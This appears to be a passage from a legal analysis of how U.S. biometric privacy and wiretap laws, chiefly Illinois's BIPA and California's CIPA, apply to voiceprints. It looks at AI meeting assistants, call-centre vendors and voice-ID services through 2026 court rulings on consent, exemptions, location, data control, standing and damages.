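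Fireflies' terms state that a user consents to the storage of recordings of any meeting the user joins. Cruz argues that these terms bind only people who register, click to agree or otherwise use the service themselves. Her proposed class excludes anyone who accepted the terms before Fireflies collected their data. The case therefore focuses on people who had agreed to nothing, and her lawyers can avoid arguing about whether such terms could amount to a written release.

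Cruz's technical argument, that naming the speakers "necessarily" means creating a template of each person's vocal characteristics, is weaker. A meeting platform can identify whose connection is carrying the sound, and an assistant with access to that information can label a transcript without measuring anyone's voice. However, Fireflies advertises that it distinguishes speakers in "audio files" as well as meetings. An audio file often contains only the mixed sound, so the company probably has software that separates people by voice. Cruz would still have to show that this software ran on her meeting. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that Ethan Fricker filed a similar suit against Fireflies in another Illinois federal case in March 2026.

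Microsoft faces the same kind of claim over Teams, which hosts the meeting itself. Five Illinois residents sued the company in federal court in Washington State on February 5, 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Teams hit with a class action lawsuit*. They allege that Teams' transcription feature creates voiceprints of the people in a meeting without the consent that BIPA requires. In May, Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Basich et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that "routine transcription functions" do not create voiceprints because they do not personally identify anyone.

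That defense depends on whether data must actually identify someone or only be capable of identifying them, which is unsettled. If capability is enough, Microsoft may be in a worse position than a small note-taking company, because many people in a Teams meeting are signed in under their own names. But Microsoft can obtain consent more easily, because it controls the screen people see before they join and could put a notice and a signature button there for both guests and account holders. Fireflies would need the platform or the host to show such a notice, and would still have to receive each person's release.

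In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee, a federal judge in San Jose, California, refused to dismiss a BIPA claim and several wiretap claims against Otter.ai, another meeting assistant, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The ruling means the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, would be enough to support these claims, but it does not establish that Otter collected voiceprints. Plaintiffs have also sued Zoom over its meetings and, in August 2026, Walmart over its customer calls.

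### Consent through terms of service

The California suit that Meta won in September 2026 shows how much easier consent is to prove when the law does not prescribe its form. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that Nicholas Robinson claimed Meta had collected his voiceprint when he made a call on Messenger. Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case on September 15, finding that Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service.

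Robinson sued under an anti-hacking law, not a biometric one. Anti-hacking laws prohibit access without permission, so a user's agreement to general terms can defeat the claim even if the user never read them. BIPA is stricter because it requires a company to name the biometric data, the purpose and the duration before it collects anything. A broad clause about using customers' information would be unlikely to pass the test that the court applied to Amazon. Kimery notes that the separate BIPA case against Meta continues.

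Terms of service also work unusually well for Messenger because everyone on a call has an account and has accepted the same terms. But anyone with a link can join many online meetings, and anyone can phone a restaurant. In those settings, the company has its customer's agreement but often has none from the other people whose voices it records.

A rule that accepts general terms as consent therefore protects the users of large platforms least. A user who accepted the terms may have given up the claim, while a guest who never saw them can still sue. The difference in privacy risk does little to justify this. If anything, the user is easier to identify, because the company already knows their name and has more recordings of their voice.

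### Wiretap law

Wiretap laws protect a conversation whether or not anyone computes a voiceprint from it, so plaintiffs can sue under them without settling what a voiceprint is. The laws differ mainly in how many people must consent. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party's consent is generally enough (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*), so a recording is normally lawful even if only the meeting host consents.

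The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is stricter. Section 631 prohibits intercepting communications in transit without authorization. Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications unless all parties consent, and section 632.7 applies the same requirement to certain calls on cellular and cordless phones. None of these provisions requires a signature. A caller who hears that a call is being recorded and stays on the line may have consented, though perhaps only to what the announcement described.

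#### When the vendor is a third party

A person cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation. If a pizza shop records a customer's call with a tape recorder, the shop is doing the recording and the recorder's manufacturer is not involved. An AI vendor that receives the call on its own servers is harder to classify, and California cases often depend on whether the vendor is the shop's tool or a third party listening in.

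Judges have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is a third party to a conversation. Under one, the vendor counts as an extension of its customer unless it actually uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the other, it is a third party if it is capable of using the conversation that way. This capability test differs from BIPA's, which concerns whether data could identify someone. A vendor that cannot recognize any caller could still be a third party because it could use the calls to improve its product.

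Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California chose the capability approach in February 2025 in *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about Google's AI tools for customer calls. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes a case that soon followed. A customer named Taylor phoned a Domino's in California to order pizza and, she alleged, thought she was talking to an employee. She claimed that an AI company called ConverseNow had intercepted the call, recorded her name, address and credit card details, and used such recordings to improve its services. The judge applied the capability approach and let the claims under sections 631 and 632 go ahead. Holland & Knight (2026) report the same approach in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that allegedly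 spotted phrases and detected sentiment in calls.

The capability approach is easier for plaintiffs because they rarely know what happens to a recording after the call. But almost any cloud service could technically use the data that passes through it, so the test may treat vendors as third parties even when they only do what their customers ask. The extension approach avoids that result but benefits vendors that hide how they use recordings, at least until the plaintiff can demand documents.

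Many vendors now supply evidence themselves that they use callers' conversations for their own purposes. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, one of the cases that Bleicher and Landis review, a woman called a Chipotle restaurant and an AI agent answered. She alleges that it transcribed the call, collected her credit card information and kept the data to improve SoundHound's AI models. Her lawyers quote SoundHound's privacy policy to argue that the company uses conversations for its own purposes. They also argue that an announcement that the call "will be recorded" does not tell a caller that a separate AI company is receiving it. If they are right, the usual recording announcement would not be enough to establish consent at many automated call centers.

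Otter argued that it acts only for whoever holds the account or hosts the meeting, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports. Judge Lee found it plausible that Otter had kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models, so the plaintiffs could argue that it was a third-party eavesdropper. Lee dismissed their computer-hacking claims, and Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had not adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lee let the plaintiffs amend the complaint.

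#### Lisota and the limits of federal law

An Illinois case shows how differently the federal act can apply to similar software. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Megan Lisota was a patient at a clinic that got its phone service through Heartland, which handles administration for dentists and used an AI-supported system from RingCentral. She alleged that the system recorded, transcribed, summarized and analyzed patients' calls without her knowledge or consent, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act*. Heartland allegedly used the results to identify and triage callers and to find missed chances to schedule appointments, according to the National Law Review.

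On January 13, 2026, Judge Lindsay Jenkins held that Lisota had suffered an injury that allowed her to sue, but dismissed her claim. The federal act exempts communication service providers acting in the ordinary course of their business. Analyzing calls was a core part of the service RingCentral sold, so the exemption applied, and Heartland was not liable merely for buying the service. Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026) presents the decision as an answer to plaintiffs who have used decades-old wiretap laws to challenge AI call centers.

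With the court's permission, Lisota filed an amended complaint. She argued that the defendants' reading would leave no limiting principle. The objection is serious because a company could then exempt almost any form of listening by selling it as a feature. Jenkins nevertheless dismissed the case again on July 24, 2026, as Busch reports in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

*Lisota* may help meeting assistants less than it helps phone companies. RingCentral provided both the phone service and the analysis, whereas an assistant such as Fireflies joins a meeting that runs on another company's service. Its lawyers would first have to show that it provides a communication service. The ruling also doesn't cover state law, because Lisota sued only under the federal act. The same call center could be lawful under *Lisota* and still face a trial under CIPA if a caller were in California.

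#### Getting around one-party consent

Plaintiffs have also directly challenged the federal rule of one-party consent. *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in California in July 2026, concerns a note-taking program that captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers instead of sending a visible bot into the meeting. According to Bleicher and Landis, the plaintiff alleges that Granola advertises this as an advantage because the other participants won't know the software is there. Granola offers chat messages and video watermarks as notice, but the user has to turn them on. For certain subscription plans, the company allegedly also uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, which participants without an account cannot do.

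Under the federal act, one party's consent is not enough when someone intercepts a conversation for the purpose of committing a separate crime or tort. The plaintiff argues that Granola's violations of CIPA and other laws meet that condition. This is hard to argue if the CIPA violation is the recording itself, because the recording must have been made in order to commit a separate wrong. A claim that the company recorded people in order to misuse their data afterwards fits the condition better, but the plaintiff would have to prove that purpose.

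Courts dismiss some suits before considering consent. In July 2026 a federal court in California dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a case about AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet that Google had allegedly turned on by default. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI accessed or shown how that access harmed them. They also could not seek an order against the features, because they could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint. The court's reasoning about turning the features off would apply less well to a guest like Cruz, who had no account in which to turn anything off.

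#### What wiretap law misses

Wiretap law can apply to voice matching during a call. Nuance sold Gatekeeper to banks and other businesses. The product allegedly recorded callers, created voiceprints and used them to check identity. In 2024, a federal judge in the Northern District of California allowed part of a suit over Gatekeeper, *Turner v. Nuance*, to continue.

The position changes if the matching happens later. Suppose a retailer announces in 2024 that it records calls for quality control, and every caller stays on the line. In 2027 it buys speaker recognition software and runs it on the archive. This doesn't intercept any conversation, and the callers all agreed to the original recording. A caller could argue that consent to being recorded for quality control didn't include consent to a search by voice, much as Thompson argues about her Chipotle call. But that argument depends on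 the scope of the 2024 announcement, and it is harder to make if the retailer had no plan to match voices when it recorded the call.

The federal Wiretap Act protects the "contents" of a communication, defined by their substance or meaning, but a voice embedding is useful because it leaves out most of what a person said. A company could delete every word, keep only the embeddings and still recognize the callers.

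| | Federal Wiretap Act | California's CIPA | BIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement the company needs | Generally one party's | All parties' | Each person whose voiceprint it collects |
| Form of consent | None prescribed | None prescribed | Written notice and a signed release |
| Matching a lawful recording later | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if it involves collecting a voiceprint |

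In most states, the law requires consent to record someone but not to search the recording later. That was reasonable when searching an archive meant paying people to listen to it.

### Whether bystanders can consent

Julia Bloom Stebbins, the fourth plaintiff in *Wilcosky*, never enrolled in Alexa's Voice ID. She alleged that when she spoke near Jason Stebbins's device, Alexa took her voiceprint to check whether her voice matched his. Amazon argued that BIPA could not protect a "total stranger" whom it had no way of identifying. The court refused to limit the act to people who have a relationship with the company, because the act contains no such limit. Meta has since defeated a similar claim by a non-user in *Zellmer*, which makes Amazon's argument somewhat stronger but does not bind Illinois courts.

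Her claim raises a technical problem, because a device has to compare voices to know which speakers have not consented. The software may therefore have to take a bystander's voiceprint to find out that the bystander has not agreed to it. ID Tech's *Judge's BIPA Ruling Opens Door to Claims from Any Illinoisans* reports Amazon's warning that the ruling could affect access to voice technology in Illinois. Amazon has an interest in giving that warning because it is being sued, but the engineering difficulty is real. Legislators could solve it by allowing software to compute a temporary embedding, compare it with those of enrolled users and discard it if there is no match, but BIPA has no such exception.

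Consent is much more practical in a scheduled meeting, because the organizer has the guests' email addresses and each guest can receive a written notice in advance and sign it by clicking. If a platform receives each person's audio separately, it could exclude anyone who declines from its voice analysis and still transcribe what they say. A company that finds this too difficult can label speakers by the connection their audio comes from, or leave them unlabeled. Companies that risk liability therefore have a reason to build products that collect less, even if few guests read the notice.

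Requiring companies to ask for consent also puts the burden on the right party. The guest gets little from the voiceprint and cannot change their voice if someone steals it, the danger legislators stressed in BIPA's findings. The vendor chose how the software works and is the only one that knows what it computes.

But many guests have little choice about clicking. A job applicant is unlikely to object to the interviewer's note-taking software, and a patient who needs an appointment will probably accept whatever the clinic's phone system requires. People also agree to so many terms that they may learn nothing from one more notice. People sharing a conference-room microphone, or a relative talking in the background of a call, would not receive the notice, so the company could hardly obtain a valid release from them.

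Consent is even harder to get for old recordings. An Illinois broadcaster with an archive like the BBC's could not find most of the people in it, and many would be dead. If the embeddings count as voiceprints, the broadcaster could not lawfully create them for anyone it failed to reach. In practice, a consent requirement would then be a ban for archives. That may be right for a data broker that wants to search millions of voicemails, but it is a poor rule for a historian looking for a speech by a particular politician. Unlike a consent requirement, a rule about the purpose of a search could distinguish between the two, though someone would have to check that companies kept to the purpose they declared.

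## Who falls outside the law: exemptions, location and control of the data

A company can create voiceprints without consent and still not be liable under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy act. The act exempts some businesses, does not apply outside Illinois and covers only companies that control the data. In 2026 federal appeals courts accepted all three defenses, in two cases about phone calls and one about photographs.

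### Banks and the companies that check voices for them

The brokerage Charles Schwab let customers confirm their identity over the phone by voice. Nuance Communications supplied the system, which compared each caller's speech with a mathematical representation of the customer's known voice. Norma Cisneros, a Schwab customer, sued Nuance under BIPA for failing to obtain written consent or publish a retention schedule. She could not sue Schwab, because section 25(c) exempts financial institutions and their affiliates subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on customer privacy at financial companies. On August 28, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026, reproduced by Law.co) that Nuance was exempt too.

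A software company can count as a financial institution because of a chain of definitions:

1. BIPA takes its meaning of "financial institution" from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.
2. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers any institution whose business is engaging in the financial activities described in a federal banking statute.
3. The banking statute includes any activity that the Federal Reserve Board has determined to be closely related to banking.
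4. A Board regulation lists "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions" as such an activity.

The Third Circuit, whose territory includes Delaware, had used the same reasoning on May 12 in *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*. Judge Porter (2026) held that BIPA did not apply to Pindrop Security, which checked the voices of people who phoned the financial company John Hancock about their retirement accounts. In *Cisneros*, Judge Frank Easterbrook noted that ruling against Nuance would put two federal appeals courts in conflict over Illinois law, which he called "not an attractive prospect".

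Easterbrook held that Nuance is exempt only "to the extent that it authenticates the identity of Schwab's customers" in financial transactions. The ruling would not cover using those customers' voice data to develop an unrelated product or to recognize callers to a hotel chain. Pindrop's victory was similarly narrow, because the plaintiffs conceded that it was authenticating customers in financial transactions.

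The wording of the law could support a much broader exemption. The Board's regulation also mentions nonfinancial transactions, so a vendor that checks the voices of people phoning a pharmacy might claim to be a financial institution. Section 25(c) says that nothing in BIPA applies "in any manner" to such an institution, which seems to exempt the whole company. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) describes a ruling that exempted Northwestern University because it lends significant amounts to consumers. Under that approach, a single bank contract might exempt a voice-ID vendor from BIPA altogether. Easterbrook's limit avoids this result, but he did not explain how it fits the phrase "in any manner", and vendors have good reason to challenge it.

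Judges have rejected some claims to the exemption. In a 2020 case that Lopez and Hasan also describe, a judge declined to dismiss a suit against Pathfinder, which ran an employer's fingerprint system and called itself a leader in entertainment software. Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit* reports that in 2023 the trial judge in *McGoveran* held that Amazon Web Services, which hosted John Hancock's phone line, was not exempt merely because it served a financial institution. To be exempt, a vendor therefore has to perform a financial activity itself, and under the Board's regulation checking voices is such an activity.

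The exemption usually prevents bank customers who knowingly enroll their voices from suing under the act, even though enrollment creates a voiceprint on any reading of it. Someone whose voice a meeting assistant picked up by chance may be able to sue. Legislators had a reason to leave banks out, since the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already requires them to protect customers' information. But that law doesn't require banks to get a signed release before storing a template of someone's voice.

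Illinois courts could still read section 25(c) more narrowly, as Lopez and Hasan warned before the *Cisneros* decision. Federal judges only predict what Illinois law means, and the Illinois Supreme Court can reject their prediction.

### Where the voiceprint is made

Amazon avoided liability in *McGoveran* because of where it handled the calls. Illinois statutes apply only within the state unless they clearly provide otherwise, and BIPA does not. So the plaintiffs, all Illinois citizens, had to show that Amazon's alleged misconduct occurred "primarily and substantially in Illinois".

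Amazon received the calls from AT&T on servers in Northern Virginia. It sometimes asked Pindrop, a Georgia company, to check a caller's voice, and then connected the call to John Hancock, a Massachusetts company. No Amazon employee in Illinois had access to biometric data. The plaintiffs argued that the court should look at where the harmed people were, not where the servers were. Porter disagreed and upheld summary judgment for Amazon, which he said had "no interaction with Illinois whatsoever".

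The callers had first sued in federal court in southern Illinois, which dismissed their case in 2020 because it had no jurisdiction over Amazon. The court found that the only activity in the state was the callers' own phone use. They then sued in Delaware, where the court had jurisdiction but Illinois law did not help them. They also sued in Illinois state court, and in January 2025 the Delaware judge refused to block that suit, according to Law360's *McGoveran et al v. Amazon Web Services, Inc. et al*.

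Other rulings are more favorable to people in Illinois. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a case about face recognition, the Ninth Circuit inferred that legislators meant BIPA to protect people in Illinois "even if some relevant activities occur outside the state". The court reasoned that if the violation occurred when people used Facebook in Illinois, the relevant events were mainly there. Applied to phone calls, the same reasoning would have helped John Hancock's customers, who were in Illinois when they spoke.

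Porter cited *Patel* to support his own test, and the two results are compatible if a company's relationship with the person matters. Facebook offered its service directly to people in Illinois, while Amazon received calls that a phone company had routed to it on behalf of another business. On this reading, a company that offers a voice app to Illinois users can't avoid BIPA just by keeping its servers in another state, but a supplier that handles another business's calls often can.

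In 2026 the Seventh Circuit let people sue Amazon as a group over a feature that showed shoppers how products would look on their faces. The group consists of people who used the feature while in Illinois (Duane Morris, *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*). The court allowed the group suit because the users' claims raised common questions about Amazon's liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026). Location did not stop the users from suing together, though the court did not decide that Amazon had violated BIPA.

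A rule that depends on where servers are located is easy to avoid, because cloud customers can usually choose their data center. Two Illinois residents could make identical calls, and only one might have a claim because the companies they called rented servers in different states. Callers have no way of knowing which data center a company chose. The rule makes more sense for a vendor that does not know where its callers are, since a phone's area code is only a rough guide to location.

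#### When a contract chooses California law

Meta has tried to avoid BIPA through its terms of service, under which California law governs any dispute with a user. Courts usually honor such clauses, except when the chosen law conflicts with a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the case.

In February 2024, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied that exception in the suit over Natalie Delgado's voice messages. Meta argued that California's privacy act, passed after earlier rulings against such clauses, offered comparable protection. Illston found that the act did not help Delgado because it covers only California residents. It also lets individuals sue only over security breaches, while BIPA lets anyone harmed by a violation sue. Applying California law would therefore have left Delgado without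 a biometric privacy claim.

Judge Nancy Rosenstengel reached the same result in *Hartman et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* on February 20, 2026. The case concerns face filters in Messenger and Messenger Kids, but Meta's California-law clause also covers disputes about voices. Meta argued that users could have waived their BIPA rights by contract, so they could also give them up by agreeing to California law. Rosenstengel did not decide whether anyone can waive these rights. She held that a court must consider Illinois policy before enforcing the clause, and noted that users had no chance to negotiate Meta's standard terms.

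Meta also argued that California's technology industry needs predictable rules and that Meta's own conduct took place mostly in California. Rosenstengel gave more weight to Illinois's interest in protecting its citizens. The plaintiffs had sometimes used Meta's products in Florida, Arizona, Ohio and Nevada, but nothing suggested that they used them mainly outside Illinois.

A clause choosing another state's law might work better. In *Baker v. Match Group* (2024), which Rosenstengel discusses, a Texas federal court found no fundamental conflict between BIPA and Texas's biometric law. The Texas statute is not limited to Texans, and the court thought the state's attorney general could pursue claims for people elsewhere. Two Illinois federal rulings that Rosenstengel followed had rejected a similar argument about Washington State's law because individuals could not enforce it. BIPA's private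 right of action is therefore central to most of these decisions.

Even if a court refuses to apply a California choice-of-law clause, the user still has to show that the violation occurred mainly in Illinois. *Delgado* and *Hartman* prevent a company from contracting out of the act, but they do not extend it to conduct elsewhere. Companies can also change their products state by state. Swift (2026) reports in *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks* that, according to the *Hartman* plaintiffs, Meta turned off Messenger's augmented reality filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022.

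### Data that stay on the device

Many phones can recognize people without sending anything to the manufacturer. Samsung's Gallery app scans each photo on a phone, computes a template of every face it finds and groups pictures of the same person. Users sued Samsung under BIPA and alleged that they could not turn the feature off. On August 7, 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (reproduced by FindLaw).

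BIPA's duties fall on a company that is "in possession of" biometric data or that collects, captures or otherwise obtains them. Judge John Lee, writing for the court, held that all of these terms require some degree of control over the data. The users suing Samsung had described how it controlled the app, but had not alleged that it could access, modify or use the face templates, or that anyone had stored the templates outside the devices.

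Lee illustrated the distinction with a camera lucida, a prism that projects a person's image onto paper so that an artist can trace it. The company that sells the prism does not possess the artist's portraits. This is a weak comparison for an app that scans every photo automatically, and Lee acknowledged that it might stretch BIPA too far, but selling a tool that creates biometric data is still different from having the data.

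The court declined to follow a 2021 decision in *Hazlitt v. Apple*, the photo-app case in which an earlier ruling supports the capability test. The *Hazlitt* judge had found that Apple had enough control because it alone could allegedly access the face data on users' devices, and users could neither delete the data nor turn off the feature. Lee preferred an Illinois appellate decision, *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), which treated the user as the person who captures the data. But he assumed, without deciding, that Samsung's templates were biometric identifiers, so *G.T.* doesn't settle whether the law covers data that merely could identify someone, or whether software that groups unnamed people has identified them.

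State courts also require more than helping someone else collect data before they hold a company liable. In *Salinas v. Surestaff* (2026), an Illinois appeals court ruled for staffing agencies that had only a ministerial role in a biometric timeclock system, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Consumer Counterpoint Quick Take*. *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* (Bott, 2026) reports that Seventh Circuit judges seemed similarly doubtful in February 2026 that Hyundai controlled data from cameras in its cars. One judge suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might have to answer the question.

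#### Voice recognition on phones and wearables

Suppose a pair of smart glasses captions speech for someone who is hard of hearing and labels each line with the speaker's name. The glasses compute an embedding of every voice nearby and compare it with those of the wearer's friends. This is technically easy, and it can be fairly accurate because there are only a few dozen candidates.

If the embeddings never leave the glasses and the manufacturer has no access to them, *G.T.* gives the manufacturer a strong defense. BIPA may still apply to the wearer, because it regulates any "private entity", which the act defines to include an individual. Under *Barnett*, the user of the device does the capturing, so someone who wears the glasses to a dinner party might need a signed release from every other guest. But *Barnett* involved people who captured their own fingerprints and faces, and none of these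 decisions holds a device owner liable for collecting other people's data. A suit also seems unlikely, because the other guests would first have to find out what the glasses were doing.

The manufacturer of the same product faces more legal risk if it copies the embeddings to its own servers. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) advises companies to keep data on the device and retain no ability to access, modify or use it. It also says that defendants who send data to servers or keep access will probably need a different argument. Amazon's Voice ID worked on any Alexa device, which suggests that its voice data did not stay on a single device. Vendors of cloud meeting assistants are even further from Samsung's position because recordings reach their own computers.

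Backups are harder to classify. In *G.T.*, Samsung users could once copy their photos to its cloud, but the court would not infer that the face templates were copied too. A manufacturer might store encrypted embeddings that only the user can open, or be able to retrieve embeddings later through a software update. *G.T.* doesn't resolve either case. The users did not allege that Samsung had such access, and the court refused to infer it from a privacy policy under which Samsung "may collect" biometrics.

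That standard is hard for plaintiffs to meet because they usually can't inspect a company's systems before a case begins. Lee recognized the problem but thought patents and other public documents could help. Delgado had relied on such documents in her case against Meta, and they were enough for her case to survive dismissal. In that case, though, Meta accepted that it had her recordings, so the dispute was about what it could do with them.

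The Samsung rule has significant privacy benefits. A manufacturer that never receives voice embeddings can't search them across millions of customers or lose them all in a single breach. But the person wearing the glasses can still recognize the bystander's voice, and the company that designed the glasses has no duty under BIPA to ask for consent.

### Health care and government work

BIPA excludes "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected, used or stored for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. *William Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*, reproduced by FindLaw, concerned the HIPAA part of the exclusion. Gunnar sold glasses that it said relieved eye strain, and its website scanned customers' faces to show how the glasses would look on them. The trial judge accepted that this was health care and dismissed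 the case.

On July 10, 2026, the Seventh Circuit vacated the dismissal. Easterbrook noted that the district judge had accepted Gunnar's claims about eye strain without evidence, and that showing customers how they look in glasses seems to concern appearance rather than treatment. The word "under" also implied that a company must comply with HIPAA to benefit from the exclusion. The court expressly left all these questions open, so Gunnar could still win with evidence.

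Easterbrook paid closer attention to federal privacy rules here than he did in *Cisneros* seven weeks later. BIPA exempts a financial institution that is "subject to" the Gramm-Leach-Bliley privacy rules. The *Cisneros* opinion goes straight from the definition of a financial institution to the exemption, without separately examining whether those rules govern what Nuance does with voice data. The different wording of the two provisions may justify different treatment, but as a result a voice-ID vendor can get out of a case much earlier than a seller of glasses.

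The patient exclusion plausibly covers software that records a patient's voice during an examination and drafts the doctor's notes. It less clearly covers the voice of a relative in the room, who is not a patient. The exclusion would be harder to apply to a health chatbot. Squire Patton Boggs describes a 2025 ruling by a New Jersey federal court that customers who received skincare advice from AI were not patients, because no medical professional was treating them.

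BIPA also exempts contractors "when working for" a state agency or local government. In April 2026 an Illinois appeals court held in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services* that a company can use this exemption even if it also has private customers. But Perkins Coie's *BIPA's Government Contractor Exemption* explains that the exemption covers only work within the scope of the government contract. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Court Outlines Limits of Biometric Privacy Exemption* (2026) quotes Justice Matthew Bertani's statement that a contractor is not exempt "while pursuing private undertakings". A vendor that checks voices for a county benefits office could therefore still be liable for doing the same for a supermarket.

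Companies with no obvious connection to government have also tried this defense. In *Hartman*, Rosenstengel let Meta argue that it was a government contractor, although the plaintiffs objected that Meta had not identified any relevant government work. She treated the exemption as a defense Meta must prove, so the plaintiffs did not have to rule it out in their complaint.

### Standing and the risk of a stolen voiceprint

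A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. At the *Cisneros* hearing in October 2025, the judges repeatedly asked what harm the plaintiff had alleged and then requested further written arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voiceprint Storage Privacy Suit Lawyers Pressed on Injury Claim* (2025).

Under *Bryant v. Compass Group*, a 2020 Seventh Circuit decision, a person has standing to sue a company that collects biometric data without written consent, but not one that merely fails to publish a retention schedule. Cisneros therefore had standing on her consent claim, and the court could decide whether Nuance was exempt. It found that Nuance was exempt, so her retention claim failed too.

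While discussing that claim, Easterbrook wrote in a parenthesis that, as far as the judges could see, Nuance's stored data could confirm a caller's identity but "cannot be used to imitate" the caller's voice. He called one-way systems of this kind "inherently secure". Other defendants are likely to quote this remark.

This is not true of all voice templates. The synthesis network in Jia and Zhang's 2018 cloning system needed only a speaker's embedding and a written text, not the original recording. Someone who stole only the embedding could therefore, in principle, have used the network to generate speech in that speaker's voice.

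The experiment does not show that a thief could do the same with Schwab's files. A synthesis network works with the kind of embedding it was trained on, and Nuance may use another kind, encrypt its templates or store less detail about how a voice sounds. A thief would probably need Nuance's software to compute embeddings of other recordings and train a synthesis network on them. That obstacle depends on how well each company protects its system, so stored voice data is not inherently secure.

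The judges had no technical evidence on any of this because the case ended on the pleadings, before Nuance had filed an answer. Cisneros had not alleged that anyone had leaked her data or that a leak could cause loss. The remark also did not decide the case, because the court found standing on the consent claim and left the question about retained data unresolved. A future plaintiff could present expert evidence that embeddings can be turned back into speech.

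A thief with the right software could also compare a stolen template with other recordings to find out where else the customer had spoken. If the customer's name was attached to the template, the thief might be able to identify them as an anonymous caller to a radio station or a helpline. The template was designed for this kind of matching, which requires no synthetic speech.

A plaintiff's lack of standing would not necessarily end the case. A federal court that finds no injury cannot decide the claim, but an Illinois court may still hear it, and BIPA does not require proof of actual harm, as Squire Patton Boggs notes. Companies that want to rely on *Cisneros* may even prefer plaintiffs to have standing, because the decision binds federal trial judges in Illinois but not state judges.

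### A worked example: one call to a bank

Suppose Ana, at home in Chicago, phones her bank to transfer money. A cloud host receives the call on servers in Virginia and passes the audio to a voice-ID vendor in Georgia. The vendor computes an embedding of her voice, matches it to her stored template and tells the bank that the caller is Ana, though nobody has asked her to sign a release.

Under the 2026 federal decisions, Ana probably can't recover from any of the three companies under BIPA. The bank is exempt as a financial institution, and the vendor is exempt because it authenticates customers in financial transactions. The host has no such exemption, but it acted outside Illinois.

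The table shows how the answer might change if the host and the vendor processed the call in Illinois, or if Ana phoned a clothing retailer there instead. These are inferences from the decisions, and they assume that nobody obtained a written release.

| Company | Call to the bank, processed in Virginia and Georgia | Call to the bank, processed in Illinois | Call to an Illinois retailer, processed in Illinois |
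|---|---|---|---|
| The business Ana calls | Exempt | Exempt | Liable if it obtains her voiceprint |
| The voice-ID vendor | Exempt | Exempt | Probably liable, unless the financial exemption also covers nonfinancial transactions |
| The cloud host | Probably not liable, because of location | Liable if it obtains or controls her voiceprint | Liable if it obtains or controls her voiceprint |

Moving the processing to Illinois would remove the host's best defense, but Ana would still have to show that the host did more than transmit the sound. A host that stores voiceprints for its customers would be in a worse position than one that only forwards calls. How much worse depends on whether it can access the voiceprints, which Ana could hardly find out without suing.

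Suppose the vendor keeps Ana's embedding and uses it to recognize her when she phones its other customers, including a hotel and an insurance comparison site. The limit in *Cisneros* suggests that the financial exemption would not cover her call to the hotel. But if the vendor does the matching in Georgia, it can still argue that BIPA does not apply. If that argument succeeded, Ana would be left with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's rules on how her bank handles her information. Regulators enforce those rules, and she cannot sue under them.

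## Damages, penalties and deletion orders

The consequences of breaking a voice privacy law depend largely on who can enforce it. Under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy act, anyone whose voiceprint a company unlawfully collects can sue for a fixed sum, and thousands of people can sue together. In most other states, only officials can act. Officials bring few cases, but they can often demand more money for each violation than BIPA's fixed sum, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can make a company delete data and software.

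### What a plaintiff can recover under BIPA

Under section 20 of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (*740 ILCS 14/20*), a person who wins a lawsuit can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The court can also award legal fees and issue an injunction, which could require a company to stop collecting voiceprints or to delete those it has.

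The act provides no damages unless a violation was at least negligent. A company that computed embeddings only to separate the speakers in a meeting might therefore argue that it reasonably believed it had no voiceprints. That argument gets weaker with every ruling that adopts the capability test, under which data count as a voiceprint if they could identify someone. A company that continues after such a ruling against it also risks the $5,000 award.

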